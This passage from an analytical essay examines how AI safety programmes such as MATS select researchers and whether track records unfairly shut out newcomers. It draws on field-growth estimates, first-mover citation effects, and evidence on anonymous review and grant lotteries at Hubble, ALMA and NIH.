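The four marks mostly rise and fall together. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation. That factor could be real all-round quality or a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow rates everything about her highly. Most mentors are rating people they chose themselves, and a mentor who picked a fellow because of a friend's recommendation may be slow to admit that the friend was wrong.

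Other measures of performance barely agree with mentors' ratings. Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers score it. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between those scores and mentors' ratings of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in successive cohorts. The plan scores also had almost no correlation with whether the fellow later published. Before trying to predict which applicants will do well, a selector therefore has to decide which of these measures to use.

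Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 from cohort 6.0 to 9.0. MATS takes this as a sign that the applicant pool limits quality more than the selection process does. But mentors may grade each cohort against what they have come to expect, which would keep the average steady even if fellows were improving. The share of fellows rated 8 or higher did rise from 25% in cohort 8.0 to 40% in cohort 9.0, when MATS added some central review.

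### Publications, where a record does help

The best evidence for track records in these data is that they help predict publications. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* tried to predict which fellows would publish after the programme. In the two cohorts where reviewers marked applicants' publication records, that mark contributed more to the prediction than anything else. A programme that wants papers therefore has reason to favour people who have already written some.

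The full models had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, but MATS again tested them on the same people it had used to build them. One cohort's model was based on only 21 people, and its true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.97. Fellows from cohort 9.0 had also had only about six months to publish, and about one in seven had done so. The people who publish in that time are likely to be those who know how to write a paper quickly or arrived with one half finished. Someone from another discipline who needs a year to learn the field would count as a failure.

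Papers may also matter less than the fellowship's other benefits. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery* summarises a survey of 123 alumni, who credited the fellowship with giving them connections and a stronger CV more often than with teaching them skills. The survey was voluntary and probably over-represents successful people. If the respondents are right, though, MATS mostly provides the connections and credentials that selectors elsewhere look for, and the people it turns away fall further behind.

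### Trying again, and agreeing with the field

About a quarter of applicants in summer 2026 had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. It attributes most of the difference to the earlier stages, but the figures suggest otherwise. Returning applicants were about 1.6 times as likely to reach empirical stream review and, once there, 1.8 times as likely to be ranked (25.9% against 14.6%). Their average scores at that stage were nearly the same as first-timers', so the streams must have seen something that the scores didn't measure.

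Returning applicants may have spent the time between applications learning the field, or got to know a mentor, or perhaps only those who came close the first time applied again. MATS asked whether people had applied before but not when or how far they got, so it can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, a rejected newcomer has little reason to treat a first rejection as final.

Past involvement in AI safety mattered surprisingly little. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants had taken part in predicted selection hardly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.53. Years of involvement did slightly better, at 0.60. (The form had a bug that scrambled some of the details, but not these two answers.)

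Answers to a different question predicted better than either whether a stream would rank an applicant. MATS asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and compared their order with its own reference order. Streams ranked 3.8% of applicants in the fifth that agreed least with the reference order and 15.1% of those in the fifth that agreed most. This seems good for newcomers, because someone can learn how people in the field think by reading for a few weeks, without a job or a referee. But it could also filter out people who understand the arguments and disagree with them, and fresh disagreement is part of what outsiders offer. MATS hasn't tested whether fellows who agreed with the reference order did better research.

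### What fellows can't reveal about rejected applicants

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and that the programme has produced more than 215 publications in four years. These are good results, but there is no matching figure for rejected applicants.

The ratings of admitted outsiders can't show whether the programme wrongly rejects other outsiders either, even if there were 900 of them instead of nine. Suppose a programme admits only the applicants who would earn a rating of at least 7, and admits all of them. Of 100 outsiders who apply, 10 would earn a 9 and the other 90 a 5. Of 100 insiders, 20 would earn a 9, 40 a 7 and the rest less. The programme admits 10 outsiders, who average 9, and 60 insiders, who average about 7.7. The admitted outsiders have a much higher average, but the programme was still right to reject the other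 90, who would each have earned a 5.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In the earlier model of a fair selector, the newcomers who got in were slightly weaker on average than the incumbents, even though the selector rejected nearly all the most able newcomers. A programme has to compare the people closest to its cutoff, and MATS has far too few outsiders there to do this.

MATS could learn more by following the people it rejected. It already tracks its alumni's publications and keeps every applicant's score, so it could look up what distant applicants who narrowly missed the cutoff have published since. If many of them went on to do good safety research without the fellowship, MATS probably discounts distant applicants too heavily. If few did, the result would be harder to interpret, since some may have left the field only because MATS rejected them.

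## Does fast growth make shutting out newcomers more costly?

When a field is growing fast, rejecting a good newcomer and admitting a poor one both do more harm. Few people in such a field have been there long, so a rule that requires experience in the field excludes almost everyone. Few are senior enough to train newcomers, so admitting the wrong person wastes training time that is already scarce. How much this matters depends on how quickly AI safety is growing, and estimates of that are rough.

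### How many people work on AI safety?

The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours estimated in January 2023 that about 400 people were working directly on reducing existential risk from AI, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000.

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, made a more detailed count. He listed about 120 organisations and guessed how many full-time staff each had working on safety, using team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The total was about 1,100 people, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy.

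The true number is probably higher. McAleese estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 technical safety researchers, but one reader thought it had more than 40. Another reader noticed that the new figures for past years were all higher than those in McAleese's 2022 count, and inferred that the real technical total might be 50% to 100% above the new estimate. The list also leaves out people who study safety in ordinary university departments without calling themselves safety researchers.

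McAleese's fitted curves give annual growth of 21% for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. These rates are probably too low, because the method assumes each organisation has been its present size since it was founded. It counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, for example. The curves therefore include growth from new organisations but not from hiring at existing ones. McAleese had estimated a total of 400 people in 2022, and growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is about 40% a year, although the later count also covers more organisations. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes growth from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, which works out at about 54% a year.

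Nobody seems to have published a full headcount for 2026. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (March 2026) guessed that the people working on safety at AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

The number of papers has grown much faster than the number of staff. One project used a language model to pick out the AI safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences and found 101 in 2023 and 744 in 2025. It found 999 in 2026, before the third conference had taken place.

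### How many of them have been there long?

Suppose a field has N people today, has grown at a steady rate g, and nobody has ever left. Everyone who was there k years ago is still there, and there were N × e^(−gk) of them. The share of the field with at least k years' experience is therefore

share = e^(−gk)

Here g is the continuous growth rate, equal to ln(1 + r) when the field grows by a fraction r each year. If the field doubles every two years, g is about 0.347, and the share with five years' experience is e^(−1.73), or 18%.

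| Growth per year | At least 3 years | At least 5 years | At least 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 92% | 86% | 74% |
| 21% | 56% | 39% | 15% |
| 41% (doubling every two years) | 35% | 18% | 3% |

McAleese's two totals put AI safety close to the bottom row, and the fitted curve for technical staff puts it in the middle one.

If ability is unrelated to time in the field, a rule requiring five years in the field would keep nearly nine of the ten ablest people in a field growing at 3% a year, but fewer than two in a field that doubles every two years. These figures leave out people who haven't entered the field yet, all of whom the rule excludes.

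These shares are lower when people leave the field. If a fraction d leaves each year regardless of experience, only e^(−dk) of those present k years ago remain, and the share with at least k years' experience becomes e^(−(g+d)k). With d at 10% a year, the share with at least five years' experience falls from 18% to 11% in the doubling field and from 86% to 52% in the slow field.

The share of experienced researchers also depends on who leaves. Suppose half of all entrants to the doubling field quit after exactly one year and everyone else stays for good. About 19% of the field then leaves each year, nearly twice the earlier rate, but the share with five years' experience falls only to 14%.

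Employers can't insist on long experience in a field this young. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that few people can claim five years of direct AI safety experience, so employers look for strong records on similar projects elsewhere, along with evidence that the candidate cares about the risks. BlueDot has an interest in that message because it runs a free introductory course that it says employers value as a sign of motivation, but it is right that few people in a fast-growing field can have worked there for long. Growth thus pushes employers from field-specific records toward general ones, which helps people established in other fields, such as an economist with forty papers, but not a graduate who has yet to publish.

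### The advantage of being early

People who enter a field early also build records that later entrants can't match, partly because of timing. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, started from a simple model in which each new paper cites earlier ones in proportion to the citations they already have plus a constant r. The constant gives uncited papers a chance. If a paper appears when a fraction t of the field's papers to date have come out, its expected number of citations is

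r × (t^(−1/(α − 1)) − 1)

where α describes how unequally citations are spread. The quality of the paper doesn't enter the formula at all.

Newman fitted the model to 2,407 physics papers on the theory of networks, a field that took off in 1998, and got r = 6.38 and α = 2.28. With those values, the expected number of citations is about 60 for a paper a twentieth of the way through the sequence and about 5 for one halfway through. In the data, the first tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations each, and the next tenth, published only a little later, averaged 26. Newman built the dataset from five famous early papers and everything that cited them, which somewhat biases the comparison toward early work.

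*First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) pairs physics papers with similar content, and the one published first tended to collect more citations. This suggests that the first papers' advantage doesn't come only from being better.

Growth increases early papers' advantage because the model measures time by the number of papers published, not in years. In a literature that doubles every two years, Newman's fitted values give a six-year-old paper 5.7 times the citations of a two-year-old one. At 3% annual growth, the ratio would be 3.1, hardly more than the age difference alone would produce. A selector who compares citation counts in a fast-growing field is therefore partly measuring how early people entered it.

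She can correct for much of this by comparing each paper with others of the same date. When Newman did so, the best papers were spread fairly evenly over the decade. A 2006 paper with 63 citations scored slightly higher than the most cited paper, which had 2,623.

Newman found no such advantage among papers on adult neural stem cells, apparently because they belonged to an older and larger literature on neural stem cells, so the earliest ones were never the only papers to cite. AI safety may be similar, since much of its research now appears at general machine learning conferences alongside thousands of other papers.

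### Does a growing field settle on its early ideas?

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that new ideas are harder to notice when a field publishes a very large number of papers. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, so authors tie their work to those papers. New ideas that arrive at the same time also compete for attention, so none of them spreads through the whole field.

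They tested this on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects.

| Papers published in the field that year | Stability of the 50 most cited papers (correlation with next year's ranking) | New papers that displace earlier work more than they build on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 0.74 | 13% |

The most cited 1% of papers in electrical engineering received 8.6% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. Veterans also change their habits as the field grows, since how often researchers cite the most cited papers depends much more on the field's current size than on its size when they entered.

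These results concern the size of a field, not its rate of growth, and large fields also tend to be old. Chu and Evans found an effect of size beyond that of the passage of time, but they concede in their supplement that they can't rule out age as the explanation. Young fields may try many directions and then settle on the most fruitful one. If so, a stable list of famous papers is a sign of progress.

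AI safety is near the small end of this range, with about 1,000 conference papers in 2026, though it also produces many preprints and blog posts. Its topics still change. Adversarial robustness, which studies how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling a model, was the largest safety topic at the main conferences from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability, which studies the inner workings of models, overtook it in 2023, and tests for dangerous capabilities have grown from almost nothing.

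Early topics haven't locked in the field's standards yet. If Chu and Evans are right, though, an outsider with a new idea has a much better chance of changing the field now than when it is ten times larger. A newcomer whom selectors turn away today may be able to get in later, but by then her idea may no longer find an audience. Her chances are worse if AI safety is really a branch of machine learning. Two of the main machine learning conferences alone accepted about 12,000 papers in 2026, so the field may already be large enough to have a settled canon.

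### Reasons a rejection may cost less

In a fast-growing field, people also become relatively experienced sooner. By the same formula, someone with two years in a field that doubles every two years has been there longer than half the people in it, compared with only 6% in a field growing at 3% a year. A year's delay therefore does less lasting harm to a newcomer's standing, provided they eventually get in.

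New places also keep opening. MATS's *Recruiting Lead* advertisement describes a plan to double the organisation's size by hiring more than 40 full-time staff in a year. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists funded or free ways into AI research for people outside the usual pipelines. Most require neither a doctorate nor earlier machine learning papers. One recent addition is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

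Training places may now be growing faster than jobs. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026. If McAleese's count of 1,100 people grew by 21% to 41% in a year, that would add only 230 to 450 jobs. Doubling the count to allow for people it missed would still give fewer than 1,000 new jobs. The comparison is loose, since some people do several fellowships and others go on to work in places the count doesn't cover. But it suggests that many newcomers who win a fellowship will face stricter selection when they apply for jobs.

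Many researchers don't go through these gates. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the conference project could retrieve, only 150 had a traceable link to a known safety organisation or funder. The rest came mostly from people who already had jobs at universities or companies and decided to work on safety. This limits how much harm the field's own selectors can do, at least to machine learning researchers. An economist can write about alignment from her existing job too, but she will find it harder to get computing power or find colleagues who know the subject.

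### Who will train them?

In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described plenty of talented juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Since each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, organisations hire people who can work almost unsupervised from the start.

The growth formula predicts this shortage of mentors. In a field that doubles every two years, people with less than five years' experience outnumber the rest by nearly five to one. In a field that grows 3% a year, people with at least five years' experience outnumber the rest by about six to one. If a mentor in the fast-growing field has four places and gives one to somebody who can't use it, a quarter of that mentor's supervision is lost, and no other mentor is free to make up for it.

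Scarce supervision makes track records count for more, and the kind employers trust most is hard for an outsider to get. According to MATS Research, employers rely most on having worked directly with a candidate or on praise from a trusted colleague who has, and they find this more informative than publications or interviews. They give little weight to ordinary academic references. The economist may have excellent references from other economists, but an alignment team won't know how to judge them. These are impressions from interviews, and MATS has some reason to stress the value of trusted references because its fellowship supplies them.

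Plenty of researchers were willing to mentor at MATS, which complicates the idea of a mentor shortage. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for about 223 fellows between them, while MATS expected to take 80 fellows. The limits were the number of places and how many mentor applicants its advisers rated highly. The advisers judged these applicants partly on their research and past mentoring, so the shortage of mentors depends to some extent on how strictly mentors are selected.

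A shortage of supervisors is a better reason to turn away beginners than to turn away experienced people from other disciplines. A new graduate will need supervision for years, while an economist who has already run projects and trained students might need help with the subject for a few months and then be able to supervise others. 80,000 Hours reports that AI safety has many early-career people and few experienced managers, and that experienced researchers sometimes end up managing because nobody else can. Rejecting people who know how to manage prolongs the shortage that makes selectors cautious.

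### If time is short

Many people in AI safety think that very powerful AI could arrive within a few years. Suppose a job will matter for three years, and a newcomer needs one year to become productive. The newcomer gives the employer two useful years, while an established researcher gives three. If the job mattered for ten years, they would give nine and ten. So short timelines make each employer more eager to hire someone who is ready now.

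For the field as a whole, however, hiring an incumbent usually adds only the difference between her value in the new job and her value in the safety job she left. Hiring a newcomer adds two years of work the field would not otherwise have had, minus the time others spend training her.

Holding a post open for an incumbent also delays the work. If a newcomer would be just as good once trained, waiting makes sense only when the wait is shorter than the training. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes employers who say they would rather leave a post empty than risk a wrong hire, and one candidate who went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. It argues that employers who take short timelines seriously should count each month of vacancy as a loss.

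That article draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and only 7 people on the hiring side. Many of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, so frustrated applicants are probably over-represented. Still, some hiring managers gave similar accounts. One organisation received 670 applications for one post, and one manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates a round who seemed ready to advance.

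Employers still have reasons to hire carefully. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operational CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. This is evidence against hiring quickly, but also against choosing people by their CVs.

### What AI agents change

AI agents can now write much of the code that used to keep people without engineering skills out of empirical alignment research. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Ryan Kidd of MATS, describes coding agents as beginning to lower this barrier. An economist with an idea for an experiment on bargaining between AI models might once have needed a year of programming practice or a willing engineer. With an agent, she could have a first version running within days.

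MATS mentors seem to prefer mathematics to machine learning engineering, which fits this story. But agents may have nothing to do with that preference, because everyone in the sample had already passed a screen that rewarded engineering.

The same AI tools may remove the work beginners used to learn on. The employers MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical tasks within two to five years. These employers also found that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools because they notice when generated code is badly designed. Juniors tend to accept it and produce systems that someone has to rewrite. Employers still mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing research agenda, but a majority of the technical organisations expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine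 experiments.

These are forecasts from late 2025, and coding agents have improved a good deal since then. No study has yet measured how many junior jobs in AI safety have disappeared, or how many people have entered the field with help from agents.

If the forecasts are right, agents will help the economist more than the graduate. The economist has spent twenty years learning to choose questions and spot weak results, although her judgement may be less reliable in a new subject. The graduate would normally learn those skills by running experiments for somebody senior, who may now give the experiments to an agent. An employer who saves money this way will still need senior researchers in five years, and somebody will have to train them.

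## What happens when reviewers see less of the record, or a lottery settles close calls?

A selector who suspects that track records count for too much can hide them from reviewers, limit how much they count, or use a lottery to choose among applicants who are nearly tied. Funders have tried all three, and the best-known attempt was in allocating observing time on the Hubble Space Telescope.

### How Hubble hides the team

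The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) decides who gets to use Hubble. Astronomers grade the proposals at home, STScI drops the weakest, and panels meet to discuss and rank most of the rest. Until 2018 the panels knew who had written each proposal.

STScI was first concerned about gender, because proposals led by men had succeeded more often for years. It invited two outside observers to the 2017 review. According to Strolger and Natarajan (2019), in *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation*, the observers found no gender bias in the grades that reviewers gave at home, but they did find it in the meetings, where panels spent much of their time discussing the track records of applicants and their colleagues. Reid (2020), in *HST TAC*, estimated that over half of the discussion focused on people instead of projects.

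In *dual-anonymous review*, applicants and reviewers don't know each other's identities. *HST Cycle 34* (Jones, 2026) sets out the current Hubble rules. A proposal leaves out names and institutions and can't describe the team even in general terms. Applicants cite their own papers as if somebody else had written them. Reviewers must assume that the team can do the work, and an STScI staff member sits in on the discussion and can halt it if it turns to who the applicants might be.

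The panel considers a team's expertise only after it has finished ranking the proposals. Members then spend about 20 minutes reading expertise statements for the proposals they have recommended. They can ask STScI to disqualify a team for a glaring gap in skills, but only by consensus and with detailed reasons. Never having used Hubble data doesn't count as such a gap. The panel can't give the freed telescope time to another proposal, so it gains nothing by disqualifying a team. Jones reports that no proposal has been disqualified at this stage in eight years.

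That might mean that everyone who can write a winning proposal can also carry it out, or that the check is too weak to catch anyone. As another safeguard, though, STScI assigns a scientist to advise every newcomer to the telescope, and it doesn't run a programme that proves infeasible.

### Did more newcomers win?

Reid counted the accepted proposals whose principal investigator (PI), the person leading the project, was new to Hubble.

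| Cycle | New PIs | Accepted proposals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6 | 196 | 3% |
| 20 | 29 | 231 | 13% |
| 21 to 23 | 51 | 777 | 7% |
| 24 | 5 | 228 | 2% |
| 25 | 21 | 340 | 6% |
| 26 (first anonymous cycle) | 6 | 40 | 15% |
| 27 | 51 | 182 | 28% |
| 28 | 55 | 168 | 33% |

Cycle 26 is weak evidence by itself. It had only 40 winners, and newcomers' 15% share was hardly different from the 13% they reached in cycle 20, when reviewers could see every name. The next two cycles are much more convincing, because newcomers led 106 of 350 accepted proposals (30%), compared with about 6% over the seven cycles before the change.

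The increase has lasted. Watkins and Hamanowicz (2025), in *Hubble Cycle 33 Proposal Selection*, report that 41 of 136 successful PIs were new to Hubble, again 30%. STScI's *HST Cycle 33* (2025) shows that each cycle from 27 onwards had between 39 and 61 PIs who were new to both Hubble and the James Webb Space Telescope. Some Hubble veterans may have switched to Webb in recent years, which would raise the newcomers' share, but that wouldn't explain the jump in 2019, two years before Webb launched.

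More newcomers may also have applied. The winners included about 7 new PIs for every 100 experienced ones before the change and about 43 afterwards, a sixfold rise. Reviewers could have become six times more favourable to newcomers relative to veterans, six times as many newcomers could have applied relative to veterans, or both could have risen about two and a half times. STScI's published counts aren't detailed enough to tell which happened. *HST Cycle 34* (Hamanowicz 2026) lists 672 people leading 884 proposals for the latest cycle but doesn't separate out the new ones. *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction* (Berkowitz 2021) reports that when STScI polled astronomers before the change, junior scientists seemed more willing to lead a proposal under anonymous review. So at least some of the rise probably came from applications. A funder should welcome more applications from newcomers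 too, since people who expect to lose often don't apply.

Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz (2026) report in *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* that 111 of 240 successful PIs, or 46%, had never led a Webb programme. This share looks even better for newcomers, but Webb is only in its fifth cycle, so many senior astronomers are still new to it. Universe Today's *Demand for JWST's Observational Time Hits A New Peak* reports that the number of people leading Webb proposals grew by 17% in the latest round, and its figures imply that the number of proposals grew by about 22%. Part of the growth in proposals therefore came from people submitting more each.

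### A telescope where it didn't help beginners

The ALMA observatory in Chile hid applicants' identities in 2021, with much less dramatic results. *Update on the Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Process* (Carpenter, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) found no obvious change in the share of winners who had never won before. That share was already about 30%, roughly where Hubble ended up. First-time applicants still received the worst rankings of any group.

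Veterans, the astronomers who had applied in every cycle, used to get the best rankings, but their rankings fell to about average. The decline began two years earlier, when ALMA first shuffled the list of team members so that reviewers couldn't tell who led the team. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) confirmed the main pattern with more than 20,000 proposals over 13 cycles. The veterans' advantage shrank significantly, while first- and second-time applicants stayed below average.

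ALMA introduced distributed peer review, in which applicants rank each other's proposals without meeting, in the same year, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes. The most natural reading is still that some of the veterans' advantage came from their names, and that beginners' proposals were also weaker or at least less well written, which hiding names can't fix.

The results from the two telescopes also don't show what happened to the quality of the science. Berkowitz wrote in 2021 that it would take time for publication records to show whether the new winners delivered. STScI's later summaries report who won time but don't compare what newcomers and veterans did with it. In a NASA poll after the agency's first trial, 80% of reviewers agreed that the system had improved the quality of review, but this was their opinion of a process they had just taken part in.

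### The same work under different names

Experiments can show how much a name matters by sending the same work to reviewers who see different names. The applicants change from one year to the next, so comparing years can't isolate the effect of the name.

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a computer science conference. Reviewers were split at random into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names, and each paper went to two reviewers from each group. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. If reviewers who couldn't see names recommended 30% of such papers, reviewers who could would recommend about 41%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

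The reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted to read, and those who saw authors' names bid more often for papers from top institutions. A reviewer who bid for a famous author's paper may already have liked that line of work, so some of the effect could come from which reviewers read which papers.

Jürgen Huber and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 with a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known former student of his. According to *Pandora's Box*, they invited 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The share who agreed was 38.5% when the invitation named Smith, 28.5% when it named Inoua, and 30.7% when it named nobody. For the main comparison, they used only people who had agreed without seeing a name, and randomly assigned each a version of the paper that named Smith, Inoua, or nobody. They found that 23% recommended rejection when the paper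 named Smith, 48% when it named nobody, and 65% when it named Inoua.

Hiding the names would have helped the novice by 17 percentage points and hurt the laureate by 25. The effect is very large, but this is only one paper, and few authors differ as much in standing as these two.

*Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* makes a broader comparison, across 21,535 papers from 71 computer science conferences, that is closer to the situation of someone arriving from another field. Conferences that showed reviewers the authors' names published a smaller share of papers by newcomers to the conference, and the gap was largest for newcomers who had already published elsewhere in computer science. That fits a preference for insiders better than a preference for experience. However, the data cover only published papers, so newcomers may have submitted less often to those conferences.

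Showing reviewers who wrote a paper doesn't always hurt outsiders. Tomkins and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rebecca Blank on 1,498 papers at an economics journal. In it, authors from middling universities, from abroad and from outside academia did better when reviewers could see who they were. Reviewers may sometimes be more lenient when they don't recognize a name.

### Proposals are harder to judge without a name

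A paper is finished when it reaches a reviewer, so the author's record adds fairly little to what is on the page. The record is more useful for judging a proposal, because it gives some evidence of whether the applicant will do the proposed work.

In *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021) tested anonymity on 1,200 real NIH applications. The study was about race, so it used 400 applications from Black scientists, 400 matched ones from white scientists and 400 randomly chosen ones from white scientists. Staff blacked out names, institutions and other clues to identity, and new reviewers scored each application in both original and redacted form.

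Among the matched applications, redaction cut the gap between white and Black applicants from 0.20 to 0.10 standard deviations, though this could have been chance (p = 0.17 on the test planned in advance). The gap narrowed because white applicants' scores got worse while Black applicants' scores stayed the same. One explanation is a halo effect, in which reviewers had been giving credit for a familiar name or university, and white applicants had received more of that credit. Another is that the applicants had written for readers who would know who they were, and removing every mention of their earlier work made the text worse. Hubble's applicants avoid this second problem by writing anonymously from the start.

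Even after redaction, reviewers correctly named the applicant or the research group in about 22% of cases. Most didn't try to guess, but those who did were right nearly four times out of five. Redacting and checking one application took between 4 and 12 hours.

### Asking only whether the record is good enough

NIH has since chosen a milder remedy that leaves applicants' names visible. Its *Simplifying Review of Research Project Grant Applications* applies to most research project grant applications due on or after 25 January 2025. Reviewers give one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility. They don't score the team's expertise and resources, but say whether these are sufficient for the proposed project and explain any gap. One stated aim is to reduce the effect of reputation.

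Under such a rule, a scientist with 200 papers and one with 20 are both rated "sufficient" if they can do the work. That should help someone with a modest record much more than someone with none, because a graduate who has never run a project may not meet that standard. A famous name can still influence the overall score, because reviewers take everything in the application into account when they give it.

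There are hardly any results yet from the Simplified Review Framework, which panels first used in summer 2025. NIH's *Learn What Reviewers Say About Implementing the Simplified Review Framework* has video excerpts of interviews with panel chairs but no figures on who won funding.

Good figures may never become available, because NIH changed so much else almost immediately. A lapse in government funding began on 1 October 2025 and forced NIH to cancel many review meetings. To catch up, it cut the share of applications that panels discuss from about half to 30–35%. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extends this change to the round for January 2027 and lets NIH fund middle-third applications that no panel has discussed. Applications have also risen, to a record 33,640 in one round and more than 35,000 in a later one, and NIH now limits how many each investigator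 can submit.

The cut in discussion makes the framework's effect especially hard to measure. At Hubble, discussion of track records dominated the meetings, and the bias appeared there, not in the grades given beforehand. If NIH panels behave similarly, less discussion could help newcomers on its own, and a rise in their success could be mistaken for an effect of the new framework.

### Drawing lots among the close calls

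Reviewers often can't agree on which of two good proposals is better. At ALMA, where ten people rank each proposal within a set of ten, about 26% of proposals received both the best possible rank and the worst. A *partial lottery* accepts this. Say a funder has 100 applications and money for 20:

1. Reviewers score all 100.
2. The funder accepts the 10 with the best scores.
3. It rejects the 60 with the worst.
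4. It draws 10 winners from the 30 in between, so each has a one in three chance.

The loss in quality from a lottery can be small. If scores are normally distributed, the 20 highest-scoring applications average 1.40 standard deviations above the mean score and the lottery's winners average 1.23, so the funder loses about 12% of the benefit of selecting by score. If those scores correlate with quality at only 0.19, as the NIH data suggested, the average winner's quality falls from 0.27 standard deviations above the mean to 0.23.

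The main design question is how wide to make the middle group. The Swiss National Science Foundation keeps it narrow, using a method that Rachel Heyard and colleagues described in 2022. A statistical model estimates each application's rank and a range of uncertainty around it, accounting for some reviewers being stricter than others. Only applications whose range includes the funding line can enter the draw, and reviewers decide the rest.

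The British Academy went much further in a trial that began in 2022. For its small research grants, worth up to £10,000, reviewers decide which applications are good enough to fund, and a lottery picks the winners from all of those. The Academy has reported more applications from ethnic minority researchers and a wider spread of universities among the winners. As at Hubble, a change in who applies may explain much of this. The trial also had no comparison group, and researchers from less favoured universities are often experienced in their discipline, so these results are weak evidence about people entering from another field.

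The Volkswagen Foundation used both anonymous review and a lottery in Experiment!, its scheme for risky ideas. The jury read short proposals without the applicants' names and picked its favourites. A draw then chose further winners from the other proposals the jury considered fundable.

### What a lottery does for newcomers

In the earlier model of a fair selector, incumbents have eight pieces of relevant work and newcomers have one. Suppose the selector now accepts anyone with an estimated ability above 1.5, rejects anyone below 0.5, and draws lots among the rest. With equal numbers of newcomers and incumbents, and as many places as before, each person in the draw has about a one in four chance of being selected.

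| | Fixed bar at 1 | Partial lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's chance | 11.0% | 9.1% |
| Newcomer's chance | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| Incumbent with true ability of 2 | 76% | 51% |
| Newcomer with true ability of 2 | 7% | 10% |
| Average ability of those admitted | 1.37 | 1.10 |

The lottery more than doubles newcomers' chances, but it is bad at finding the exceptional ones. An outstanding newcomer's chance rises by only three percentage points, while an outstanding incumbent's falls by 25. The draw is no better than the selector at distinguishing brilliant newcomers from ordinary ones. Average ability also drops by a fifth, because in this model an incumbent's eight papers carry information about ability and the lottery discards some of it. A narrow draw like the Swiss one would reduce these losses but admit fewer newcomers.

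So a lottery makes the most sense when reviewers are close to guessing. It makes less sense for a programme that believes a few exceptional people produce most of its value, unless it has no better way to find them.

Apart from fairness, lotteries have the benefit of creating two groups that differ only by luck. A funder can follow the winners and losers to learn what its money achieves, and whether the newcomers it would normally have rejected do well. MATS can't make this comparison with its present data. Collecting enough data would take time, because a funder would need about 80 winners and 80 losers to reliably detect a difference if 20% of one group and 40% of the other later did good research.

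A lottery also rewards people for submitting more proposals, which language models have made easier to write. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz warned astronomers that the Webb telescope's selection process is not a lottery in which extra proposals raise the chance of success, and added that the people who submitted the most in the latest cycle won nothing. In a real lottery, each extra proposal that passed the first cut would raise the applicant's chance of winning, so funders who use one need to limit applications per person.

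### Where these designs would fail in AI safety

Anonymity is hard to keep in a small field. Alignment researchers post their plans and half-finished ideas under their own names, and the people who review grants read those posts. Reviewers at NIH, which funds a much larger community, still recognised about a fifth of anonymised applicants. Tomkins and colleagues cite work in which software identified who wrote an anonymous paper 40–50% of the time, and 80% of the time when the author had at least 100 earlier papers. The most established people are the easiest to recognise, so they would keep part of their advantage. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* argues that anonymity will keep failing because applicants work in niche areas and cite themselves.

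But astronomy is a small field too, and newcomers' share at Hubble still rose fivefold. NASA reviewers told Berkowitz that they felt free to concentrate on the science even when they could guess who wrote a proposal. A rule against discussing the team may help as much as removing the names.

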